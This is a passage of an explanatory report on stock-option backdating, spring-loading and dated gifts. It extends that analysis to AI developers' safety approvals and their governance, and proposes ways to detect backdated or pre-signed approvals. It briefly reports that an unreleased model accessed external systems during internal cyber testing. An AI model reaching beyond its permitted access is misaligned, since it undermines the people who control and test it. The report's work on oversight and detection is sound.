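At most of these companies, the person responsible for certifying the records was also well placed to falsify them. Heinen, Skaer and Roberts were each both general counsel and corporate secretary, the officer who normally keeps the minutes. According to the SEC, Skaer had earlier prepared papers for Mercury's grants as an outside lawyer. A second lawyer's signature would have given little protection if that lawyer had relied on the same papers.

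Brocade's finance chiefs were supposed to be another check on backdating. The SEC said that one former finance chief, Michael Byrd, had repeatedly disregarded evidence of it as far back as 2000, according to the trade publication CFO. It accused another, Antonio Canova, of failing to act properly after he received a written warning about forged option papers, CRN reported.

Directors sometimes had evidence that a grant date was false when they approved it. Mercury's compensation committee approved the executives' grants at a board meeting on 12 February 2002. Over the next three days, its members signed a consent that dated the same grants to 22 January. They did not need to know accounting to see that the date was wrong. Three outside directors later settled charges that they had recklessly approved backdated grants. The same three served on the audit committee, so the company had nobody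 more independent to catch the mistake. According to Posner, a lawyer who followed the case, Mercury's special committee concluded that somebody should have asked questions.

According to a committee member who spoke to Forelle and Bandler, Comverse's directors noticed that Alexander's eight grants fell in six different months and asked about the dates, but management told them there were valid reasons. Comparing the dates with a chart of the share price would have been a better check than asking the people who had proposed them.

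Apple's auditor, KPMG, had less chance of noticing. It received the invented October minutes, Heinen's certificate and the altered August minutes, which were consistent with one another. To find the contradiction, it would have needed another source, such as the draft minutes sent to the directors in November, or a director who could say whether the board had met on 19 October.

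## After 2006: fixed grant dates, timed news and other backdated papers

After the scandal, many companies began granting options on the same date every year, under pressure from regulators, the press and investors (Andrews, 2018, *How CEOs Reinvented the Dating Game Scandal in Stock Options*). Fixed dates make grants much easier to audit, because anyone can compare this year's date with last year's without relying on meeting minutes.

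A fixed grant date rules out backdating, but the chief executive then knows months ahead which day's share price will become the exercise price. An executive who will receive 100,000 options on 1 March gains up to $100,000 for every dollar the price is lower that day. Executives also have some control over what investors know by then. Aboody and Kasznik described this incentive in 2000, when fixed schedules were less common.

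### Prices around fixed grant dates

Daines, McQueen and Schonlau (2018), in *Right on Schedule*, found that share prices fell abnormally before scheduled grants and rose abnormally after them. According to Andrews, they studied about 1,500 companies, and the average abnormal return was −1.9% in the 90 days before the grant and 1.1% in the 90 days after. The swing was larger where executives had more to gain, and largest (−3.5%, then 3.4%) where the company was also hard to value, such as a fast-growing technology firm, because investors in these companies depend heavily on what management tells them.

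The fixed date rules out one innocent explanation, that committees like to grant options when the shares are cheap, because a fall in the share price cannot have influenced a date set a year earlier. Hindsight cannot explain a swing that lasts for months either, because companies now have only two days to pick a date. A few companies may have abandoned their schedule in years when the price was high, which would leave too many low prices among the grants that stayed on schedule, but this would not explain why prices rose afterwards.

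Daines and colleagues also found that companies lowered the price in several ways. Companies must file a Form 8-K to report important events between quarterly reports. At companies that granted many options, these announcements tended to push the share price down before a grant and up after it. The companies' earnings forecasts followed the same pattern, as did accounting choices that move profit from one quarter to the next. Some companies seem to have changed the business itself by spending more on research before a grant or delaying an investment until afterwards.

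Robert Daines, a Stanford law professor, argued that genuine bad news would not have been followed by a recovery. He was partly right, because if investors react correctly to genuine bad news, the price stays at its new level until something else moves it. But the recovery could have come from good news that the company had held back. In that case the bad news may have been true, and the executive would still have profited.

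The wording of announcements also changed before option grants. Quigley, Hubbard and colleagues studied grants at large US companies in *Unintended Consequences* (2020). Press releases used less positive language in the six weeks before the chief executive received options, according to the University of South Carolina's *CEO Stock Option Timing and the Positivity of Information Releases* (2019). The effect was strongest for underpaid chief executives and in industries where chief executives have more discretion.

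Heron and Lie, who looked at 30 days, had found at most a weak pattern around strictly scheduled grants. The two results are compatible, because a 1.9% fall spread evenly over 90 days is only about 0.6% in any 30.

Andrews reports that the manipulation was worth a little over $100,000 to the average chief executive. That is small next to the sums in the backdating cases. At Mercury, for example, a single grant gave executives options that were $6.4 million in the money. But Daines thought the newer practice might be worse, because it distorts share prices for months and gives executives a reason to delay good projects. At a company worth $5 billion, a 1.9% dip takes $95 million off the market value. Shareholders who keep their shares recover most of this, but those who sell before the grant lose money to their buyers.

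Timing news around a fixed grant date is also much harder to prove in any individual case than backdating. If a share moves by 2% a day, its return over the 90 trading days before a grant, averaged over six annual grants, has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, four times the dip that the researchers found. Ranking the days would not help, because the company did not choose the grant date. There is also no false date to disprove with emails, and each announcement may be accurate on its own.

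### Measuring from the day the SEC receives the form

Companies that kept unscheduled grants could still spring-load them, meaning grant the options just before good news. Yermack had inferred this from price rises after the grant date, but backdating produces the same rises. Sen (2008), in *The Returns to Spring-loading*, instead measured returns from the day the SEC received the form reporting the grant. The company cannot backdate that day, so a false grant date does not affect the measured returns.

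The two-day rule made this test practical because most of the good news should now come out after companies file the form reporting the grant. When companies reported grants months late, the news had usually come out by the time they filed.

Sen collected 15,774 grants to chief executives, presidents and chairmen between the end of August 2002 and October 2007, leaving out any that the company reported more than ten days late. A grant counted as scheduled if it fell within 15 days of the anniversary of a grant made the previous year. Sen compared each company's share returns with those of a portfolio of companies with similar size, book-to-market ratio and recent performance. In the 50 trading days after the company filed a grant, its shares beat the portfolio by an average of 1.79% if the grant was unscheduled and 0.56% if it was scheduled. Because the 15-day window is loose, some of the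 grants counted as scheduled were probably unscheduled.

To connect the rise with news, Sen looked separately at 2,388 unscheduled grants that companies reported between 3 and 25 trading days before announcing their earnings. The shares gained 2.12% in the 22 days after these grants, nearly twice the 1.09% for all unscheduled grants. The gains stopped after about 30 days, by which time the companies had announced their earnings.

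Heron and Lie had found almost no average return in the first few days from the filing date. Sen also found only a small return, 0.22%, in the first two days. Most of the gain came over the following weeks, so a test covering only a few days would miss most of it.

The slow rise also suggests that investors had not caught on. When chief executives bought shares with their own money, the price jumped within two days of the filing and then levelled off. After an unscheduled grant, it rose slowly for ten weeks. Anyone who bought two days after each filing and held the shares until day 22 would have beaten the matched portfolios by 9.12% a year, before trading costs.

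How many grants were spring-loaded is much less certain. Before March 2006, 53.11% of the 50-day returns after unscheduled grants were positive. Sen borrowed Heron and Lie's reasoning and assumed that honest grants split evenly, while every spring-loaded grant, a share $f$ of the total, is followed by a gain:

$$f + 0.5\,(1-f) = 0.5311, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad f = 6.2\%.$$

This is hard to reconcile with the average gain of 2.35% in the same period. If 6.2% of the grants produced all of it, each must have gained about 38% in ten weeks, and very little corporate news moves a share price that far. With a more ordinary gain of 10%, about 24% of the grants would have to be spring-loaded.

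Sen said that 6.2% was probably too low, since some spring-loaded grants are followed by a fall for unrelated reasons. Abnormal returns after honest grants are also positive less than half the time, because a few very large gains pull up the average. If 48% of them are positive, as Heron and Lie found with random dates and a slightly different measure, the estimated share of spring-loaded grants, $f$, rises to 9.8%. The average abnormal return is good evidence that spring-loading happened, but the share of grants affected could be anywhere from 6% to perhaps a quarter.

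### Whether spring-loading stopped in March 2006

The Wall Street Journal published *The Perfect Payday* on 18 March 2006. Sen divided the unscheduled grants into those before March 2006 and those from that month onward. The average gain in the 50 days after the filing was 2.35% for the earlier grants and 0.32% for the later ones, on which the trading strategy no longer made money.

Sen used this to test a defence of spring-loading. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, argued in 2006 that directors who expect good news may grant fewer options to get the same economic effect, and asked, "Who are we to second-guess that decision?" If boards were granting fewer options for this reason, they had no reason to stop when shareholders found out. But boards seem to have stopped at once, so Sen concluded that spring-loading had been a way of paying executives secretly.

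Atkins's argument also implies that spring-loaded grants should be smaller than others. But Sen found an average gain of 1.42% after the smallest quarter of grants and 3.14% after the largest quarter. Sen was comparing grants across companies, though, so a large grant could still have been smaller than the board would otherwise have given.

Sen checked whether the drop occurred because executives had become worse at predicting or timing news in 2006. Option exercises in which the executive kept the shares continued to come before price rises after March 2006 much as they had before, which counts against that explanation. A change in the mix of unscheduled grants is harder to dismiss. Companies that moved to fixed dates in these years left the unscheduled group, and the grants that remained may have been of a different kind, such as awards to newly hired executives. Some of the timing that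 vanished from Sen's sample may have reappeared around scheduled grants, where Daines and colleagues later found it.

*Stock Option Grants* also suggests that timing survived on a smaller scale. The 30-day gain after executives' grants was still 1.2% under the 2006 disclosure rules, compared with 6% before the 2002 act. The timing did not persist for directors' grants. These returns are measured from the grant date, so some of the 1.2% may come from companies using the two-day filing window to choose a price. Sen's 0.32% excludes this effect because it is measured from the filing date.

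The study draws the opposite conclusion from Sen's. Timing was more common where executives received less pay, both in total and in shares and options, and the study infers that boards knew about it and accepted it as part of an efficient contract. Bebchuk and colleagues, however, had found that executives with lucky grants before 2006 were paid more. Low pay alone also cannot establish whether boards knew, because an underpaid executive may feel entitled to make up the difference without asking the board. The finding about press releases fits that explanation equally well.

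### Three attempts to make companies disclose the timing

The SEC never banned spring-loading. In August 2006 it required companies to tell shareholders if they had a programme, plan or practice of coordinating executives' grants with the release of inside information, but it expressly took no view on whether a company could have good reasons for doing so. Sen's monthly averages change around March 2006, five months before the SEC issued the final rules, so publicity probably contributed more than the rules to the initial drop.

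The second attempt, Staff Accounting Bulletin 120 of November 2021, dealt with accounting. Under this guidance, companies must consider unreleased news when they measure the cost of a spring-loaded award. The bulletin singles out "non-routine" grants of this kind for "particular scrutiny", according to White & Case's *Equity Grant Procedures and Guidelines for the Granting of Equity Awards*. That gives companies another reason to prefer a fixed annual date. The bulletin states the views of the agency's staff and has no legal force of its own.

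The third was a rule the Commission adopted in December 2022. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) explains that the existing pay tables did not identify spring-loaded grants, so shareholders could not easily see how much the timing had been worth. Companies must now describe how the board decides when to grant options, whether it takes inside information into account, and whether the company has timed its news to affect executives' pay.

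Companies must also list in a table any option they grant a top executive between four business days before and one business day after they file a quarterly or annual report, or a Form 8-K that discloses important inside information. Suppose a company grants options on Monday and announces strong results on Thursday. If the shares closed at $30.50 on Wednesday and at $33.55 on Friday, the table must show the grant, its exercise price and the 10% rise in the share price.

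The SEC had first proposed a window of 14 days on either side of the news, which would also have included share repurchases. Companies and their lawyers objected that this would cover routine grants whose dates followed the board's meeting calendar. Several added that the information was already public, since anyone could compare the grant forms with the announcements. The SEC narrowed the window but rejected the second objection, because no one could tell from the dates whether the board had considered the timing and reduced the executive's other pay to allow for it.

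The narrower window misses much of what the researchers found. Sen's clearest evidence came from grants reported up to 25 trading days before an earnings announcement, but the table would include only those from the last few days. The table would also omit a grant made two days after a company released bad news, which is a serious gap because releasing bad news first is one of the methods Daines and colleagues describe.

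Companies can legally avoid the table. The law-firm article *The SEC Continues its Efforts to Improve Option Grant Practices*, on JD Supra, predicted that more of them would grant options at least two business days after each quarterly or annual report. That would make spring-loading ahead of those reports difficult, since their contents would already be public. A chief executive could still make the report sound gloomy to lower the share price before the grant.

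Companies whose fiscal year ends in December drafted their first disclosures in early 2025, according to Troutman's *An Early Look at New Proxy Disclosures Regarding Stock Option Grant Timing* (2025), so two annual rounds now exist. Companies must tag the disclosures in a machine-readable format, so researchers can collect them without reading thousands of proxy statements. But if companies move their grants out of the window, as the lawyers expected, the table will contain only a few grants, from companies that did not mind listing them. The grant forms would then remain the better source for measuring price patterns. The new descriptions of board policy could be more useful, for instance to test whether prices still dip before grants at companies that say they ignore inside information.

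### Exercises dated to save tax

Executives could also gain by choosing the dates of other share transactions. The table shows which price they would want in each case and how long they had to report the transaction.

| Transaction | Best price on the recorded date | Old deadline | Two business days since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option grant | Low | Up to 45 days after the fiscal year | August 2002 |
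| Exercise, keeping the shares | Low | 10th of the next month | August 2002 |
| Exercise, giving shares to the company | High | 10th of the next month | August 2002 |
| Gift of shares | High | 45 days after the fiscal year | February 2023 |

As at Mercury, a low share price on the exercise date reduces the executive's income tax and shifts part of the gain to the lower capital gains rate. Suppose an executive exercises 100,000 options at $10 when the shares trade at $30, but backdates the exercise to a day when they closed at $24. The taxable income falls from $2 million to $1.4 million. With an income tax rate of 35% and a capital gains rate of 15%, the executive saves $210,000 now and pays $90,000 more when selling the shares, a net saving of $120,000.

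The company loses more than the executive gains. Its tax deduction falls by the same $600,000, which costs it $210,000 at a 35% rate. Backdating an exercise is therefore an expensive way to pay an executive, and it is hard to see why an informed board would agree to it.

David Cicero looked for backdated option exercises in a 2007 working paper, which Sen summarises. He divided exercises into three groups by whether the executive sold the shares on the market, gave them to the company or kept them that day. Exercise dates tended to fall at a peak in the share price in the first two groups and at a low point in the third. This is the pattern one would expect if executives chose the dates to lower their taxes or raise the price they received.

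Cicero found signs of both backdating and well-timed news in all three groups but could not say how much each contributed. Sen applied the filing-date test to 23,926 exercises made after the two-day rule. When executives kept the shares, the price rose 0.96% more than the matched portfolios in the 50 days after the filing, so some of them were still exercising ahead of good news. Returns after the filing were close to zero when executives gave the shares to the company. These executives apparently did not foresee price falls, so backdating is the more likely source of any peak before the rule, when they had longer to report.

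The two-day rule cut the choice of exercise dates from several weeks to three closing prices. It did not reduce the advantage of knowing the company's news, and the gains after exercises of this kind continued beyond March 2006.

### Gifts dated to high prices

Congress and the SEC left gifts of shares out of the 2002 change. Insiders could still report gifts on the annual Form 5, up to 410 days later by the SEC's calculation. This delay meant that company officers could still backdate donations after they had lost the chance to backdate option grants.

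Someone who gives shares to a public charity can normally deduct their market value on the day of the gift. If an executive donates 100,000 shares in November, when the price is $30, but dates the gift to a day in August when it was $40, the deduction rises from $3 million to $4 million. At a 35% tax rate, this saves the executive $350,000 at the public's expense. The charity receives the same shares either way.

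A donor with inside information can get a similar result without backdating by giving the shares just before bad news. Both practices place the gift near a peak in the share price, so researchers see an inverted version of the V-shaped pattern around option grants. Burcu Avci and colleagues reported in *Insider Giving* (2021) that insiders' gifts were unusually well timed, and attributed this to both inside information and backdating. Yermack had published a study in 2009 of chief executives who gave shares to their own family foundations. The SEC cited both papers when it changed the rule.

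The date of a gift is easier to check when the recipient is an independent charity, which has its own record of the day the shares arrived. A foundation run by the donor's family has less reason to contradict the donor. The SEC accepted that a close relationship can make abuse easier, but it applied the new deadline to all gifts because none of its concerns was limited to those cases.

Since 27 February 2023, insiders have had to report gifts within two business days. Some commenters had asked for longer, arguing that estate planning is complicated, and one suggested 45 days. A later deadline would have let donors backdate over a longer period. Under the random-price model used earlier for grants, if a share moves by 2% a day, its highest closing price is on average about 1.4% above the current price when the donor can look back two days, 8% with 45 days and more than 20% with a year. On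 a gift worth $3 million, at a 35% tax rate, choosing the best day would save roughly $15,000, $80,000 and $210,000 or more, respectively.

According to the SEC, most insiders were already reporting gifts on the faster Form 4, so the rule mainly affected the minority who waited. It does not stop donors from timing gifts to come before bad results. The SEC relies on insider trading law to address such gifts. In its view, a donor can break that law by giving away shares while knowing that the recipient will sell them before the news comes out.

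## 2024–2026: AI safety approvals whose dates matter

Executives backdated option grants, option exercises and gifts of stock to get a better share price. A safety approval is an AI developer's recorded decision that it may train a model further, use it internally or release it. No price depends on the approval's date, but the approval should come after the tests it relies on and before the step it permits. If a company releases a model before approving it, the approval could not have stopped the release, and the company has a reason to record an earlier date.

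### What developers approve, and who decides

Approvals normally rest on two kinds of test. Capability tests measure whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Safeguard tests measure how well the developer's filters and monitoring would prevent such harm. Staff then weigh the results in a written assessment, often called a risk report or a safety case.

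Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, staff draft a risk report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers are creating similar risks anyway.

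Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months instead of with each release. Each report covers its models as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. If it determines that a model used only by its own staff could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

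Those 30 days start on the date of the determination, which outsiders cannot see. If staff start using a model on 1 June and the company determines on 1 August that it poses greater risks, the analysis is due by 31 August. If the company instead records the determination on 15 August, the deadline moves to 14 September. But Anthropic must revisit such internal deployments in its next risk report and discuss whether they still look reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on how it reviews models before internal deployment.

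OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) explained that a board committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

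OpenAI has been rewriting this framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company announced in August that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. An approval that covered only public release would have come too late for that incident.

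Google DeepMind (2025) says its staff write a safety case, which a corporate governance body must approve before general release. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability levels. According to Google (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, added a governance section. A critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

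All these procedures should leave dated records inside the company, such as test logs, drafts, comments and a signed decision. The public normally sees only the finished report or a shorter "system card" or "model card" describing the tests.

### Laws that fix the order

A developer that ignored its own framework used to break only a promise. Three sets of rules now attach legal consequences to some of the timing:

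| Rules | In force | Needed by the time of release | Other deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Published July 2025; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | A decision that the risks are acceptable, and a model report for the EU's AI Office | Updated reports within five business days |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A public transparency report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery |
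| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A public transparency report | Safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. The model report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable. A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it provides an interim report immediately and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The developer must keep its safety documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

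Under the code, part of the report may arrive three weeks late, but the developer must already have decided to accept the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on this "systemic risk acceptance determination". OpenAI published the document in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the EU code and the California law (OpenAI, 2026).

Under SB 53, a developer must publish its transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. For developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. These companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law sets no minimum time between finishing the tests and releasing the model, so a developer could finish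 testing, publish the report and release the model on the same day.

SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that relied on a false approval date to claim publicly that it had followed its framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million. It is less clear whether the law would cover a false date that appeared only in the company's internal files.

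New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely. It was not yet in force in early December 2026.

Unlike the two-day rule for option grants, none of these rules requires a company to file the approval itself when someone signs it. The EU model report comes closest, because the AI Office knows when it received the report.

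### Approvals written too late or signed too early

An approval can be false in two ways. In the table's invented cases, a company releases a model on 10 March each time:

| Case | Tests finished | Decision made | Date on the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated approval | 5 March | 13 March | 9 March |
| Pre-signed approval | 8 March | 4 March | 4 March |
| Late write-up | 5 March | 9 March | 13 March, recording a decision on 9 March |
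| Conditional approval | 8 March | 4 March, subject to the results | 4 March, with a check of the results on 9 March |

In the first case, nobody approves the release beforehand. On 13 March an auditor asks for the approval. The safety officer reads the test results, finds nothing wrong and signs a document dated 9 March. The tests were genuine and the model may be safe, but the record falsely shows that somebody responsible examined the results in time to stop the release.

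A pre-signed approval is one signed or settled before the evidence it claims to rest on existed. In the second case, the officer signs a statement on 4 March that tests found no dangerous biological capability, although the tests run until 8 March. The date on the document is true and comes before the release, so a check for backdating would find nothing, but the statement about the tests is false. Good results four days later do not fix this, because the officer would have signed the same statement if the results had been bad.

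The late write-up is honest because the decision was real and the document gives both dates. For the same reason, lawyers' "as of" documents in the option cases were harmless when the directors had actually decided on the earlier day.

A conditional approval can also be honest. The officer might approve the release on 4 March on condition that the model scores below a fixed limit in the remaining tests. On 9 March somebody compares the score with the limit and confirms the approval. If nobody makes the comparison, or the company raises the limit after a bad score, the condition had no effect and the decision was made on 4 March.

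An approval is hardest to judge when every date is true. Managers may have decided before the tests ended that they would release the model, then waited for the results before signing. This would also amount to a pre-signed approval, but showing it requires evidence of what they would have done if the tests had gone badly.

### Disputes about testing and release

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The company acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. It published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

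The report describes tests that were rushed but finished before the release, so it does not show that anybody signed an approval too early. A company can also still cancel a launch it has planned. The report is better evidence of pressure on the testers, who knew that a bad result would disrupt a release date the company had already chosen.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier versions of a model, called checkpoints, instead of the version it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released versions. If they were not, an approval could follow the tests and still rest on evidence about a different model. A test date is therefore of little use without a record of which version the staff tested.

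Other disputes in 2025 were about when companies published model cards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August. Readers could not tell from the publication dates whether a company had finished its tests on time or run them after people started to complain.

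In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy (Anthropic 2026). It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the limit to six months. The disclosure is mildly reassuring, because a company willing to misdate records could easily have hidden a three-day delay.

In 2026, disputes shifted to what a company had known at the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

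METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The report's conclusion was probably right, but METR thought the report had not established it. Anthropic had not claimed to have the later evidence, so this was not a pre-signed approval.

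Anthropic planned to revise the report after the review. Readers who saw only the revision could easily mistake later evidence for part of the original case, so METR published one review of the original text and another of the expected revision, and recommended that readers use the first.

The other 2026 dispute was about when a model had crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, AI research counts as dramatically accelerated if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold at the time.

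The public version of the August risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

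The date matters because once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it must obtain an outside review of any risk report whose public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Unlike the share price on a given day, which anyone can look up, the day on which a company "expects" doubled progress is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic could reach that judgment late without falsifying anything.

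By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown that an AI developer had backdated a safety approval or signed one before the evidence it cited existed. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened, because outsiders have rarely been able to see the signed decisions.

### Who outside the company sees the records

METR has probably come closest. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and conducted about fifteen employee interviews. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, training metrics, internal forecasts and figures on computing power.

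One useful item was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa points out that this date puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It can also be compared with the date of an approval for internal use, which should be earlier.

METR was investigating how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, and its published summary of the data it received does not mention signed approvals. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the investigation Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could say where the redactions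 affected its conclusions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Other METR reviews had a narrower basis. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but made no redactions. An earlier review by METR (2025) came closer to checking an actual decision, because METR saw the internal evidence Anthropic had used to rule that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. A reviewer who had the dates of that evidence and of the ruling could tell which came first.

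Access has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can still require some redactions. Its policy also provides for an outside reviewer to check, about once a year, whether the company has followed its own main procedures. That reviewer would have the clearest reason to compare approval dates with test and deployment dates.

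*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November. METR is to examine saved versions of a model, test records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending a team of six for four months, with access to training checkpoints and evaluation results. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

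Apollo's terms would limit what it could publish in a dispute over dates. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it, such as an engineer's claim that somebody signed an approval after the release, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

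The EU's AI Office receives model reports without the usual commercial redactions and can demand further documents, while California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries. Neither office has published a comparison of a developer's approval dates with that developer's internal records.

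## Detecting backdated or pre-signed AI safety approvals

Finance professors found option backdating without seeing any board minutes. Four circumstances made this possible, and each has at best a partial equivalent in AI approvals.

| What exposed option backdating | Closest equivalent for AI approvals |
|---|---|
| A daily share price that insiders could not rewrite | Release times and outsiders' records, which cannot show which date was most tempting |
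| Thousands of comparable grants | Perhaps ten or twenty major approvals a year at one developer, for very different models |
| A known motive, with a gain measurable in dollars | A known motive, but no gain that varies with the date |
| A filing date held by the SEC | None for the approval itself, though the EU's AI Office knows when it received a model report |

The difference in motive does the most damage to statistical detection. False grant dates clustered at low share prices, but someone who backdates an approval only needs a date between the tests and the release. If the tests ended on 5 March and the release was on 10 March, any date from 6 to 9 March would work, and an honest approval would carry one of the same dates.

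One of Lie's clues applies better to safety approvals. Recorded grant dates matched movements of the whole market, which executives could hardly have foreseen. The equivalent clue in an approval document is information that did not yet exist on the document's stated date.

### Comparing approvals with outside clocks

The first check compares the time on an approval with times that the developer does not control. The public sees when a model becomes available. Outside evaluators know when they received access and when they sent their findings. A cloud provider's records show when the jobs that ran the tests started and stopped, although a developer that uses its own data centres controls those records.

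An approval dated 9 March is suspect if it includes a score from a test that finished on 11 March, or a finding that an evaluator sent on 12 March. One such contradiction can be strong evidence without any statistics, like the email at Mercury in which someone asked what date the April grant was going to have.

The check will miss a careful backdater. Suppose a safety officer signs an approval on 13 March, dates it 9 March and mentions only results from before 9 March. The release time and the test records fit the false date. Only a record of the signing itself, such as the log of an outside e-signature service, would expose the backdating.

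Time zones can easily cause false alarms. Cloud providers usually keep records in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so an approval signed at 15:30 in San Francisco on 9 March 2026 seems to precede a test recorded as finishing at 22:00, although it was signed at 22:30 UTC, half an hour after the test.

Reruns are harder to rule out. Staff may approve a model on 9 March, repeat a test on 11 March to check a detail, and update the appendix with the new score. An investigator needs the document's version history and the score from the first run to exclude this possibility. The investigator also has to know which step the approval allowed, because a developer may release a model to its own staff, then to selected customers, and later to everyone.

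### Approvals disclosed late

The second check is based on studies of filing lags, in which share prices rose most after the grants that companies reported latest. If developers backdate approvals, those they disclose late should show more signs of backdating than those they disclose immediately, because a longer delay gives them more time to prepare a false record.

With options, researchers could measure "worse" by the stock's return. For approvals, they would need another measure, such as how often the text conflicts with an independent timestamp or how often the file's creation date is later than the date on the document.

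Any difference could have an honest explanation. Approvals of the most capable models involve more tests, longer reports and more confidential material, so they take longer to disclose and are more prone to clerical mistakes. A fair comparison would therefore use similar models from the same developer. It would also measure the delay until an outsider received the record, not until publication, because publication may follow a quarterly schedule.

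Such a comparison would involve very few cases. Suppose the records conflict with an outside clock for one of ten approvals disclosed promptly and five of ten disclosed late. If the two groups had the same underlying rate of conflicts, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 7% of the time.

Heron and Lie estimated that 7.0% of grants filed on time were backdated or otherwise manipulated, compared with 19.9% of those filed late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large between AI safety approvals filed on time and late, investigators would need about 110 approvals in each group, even if they could identify the false ones without error.

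### Approvals just before a deadline or before the last test

The third check looks for approvals that bunch just before a release or legal deadline and for approvals signed before the last test ended.

Approvals bunched just before a deadline mean little on their own, since approval is normally the last step before a release and people tend to finish work just before it is due. But an honest rush also leaves other traces from the same time, such as meetings, messages and document edits. If five approvals are dated the day before a deadline but nobody opened the files until the following week, a rush cannot explain the dates.

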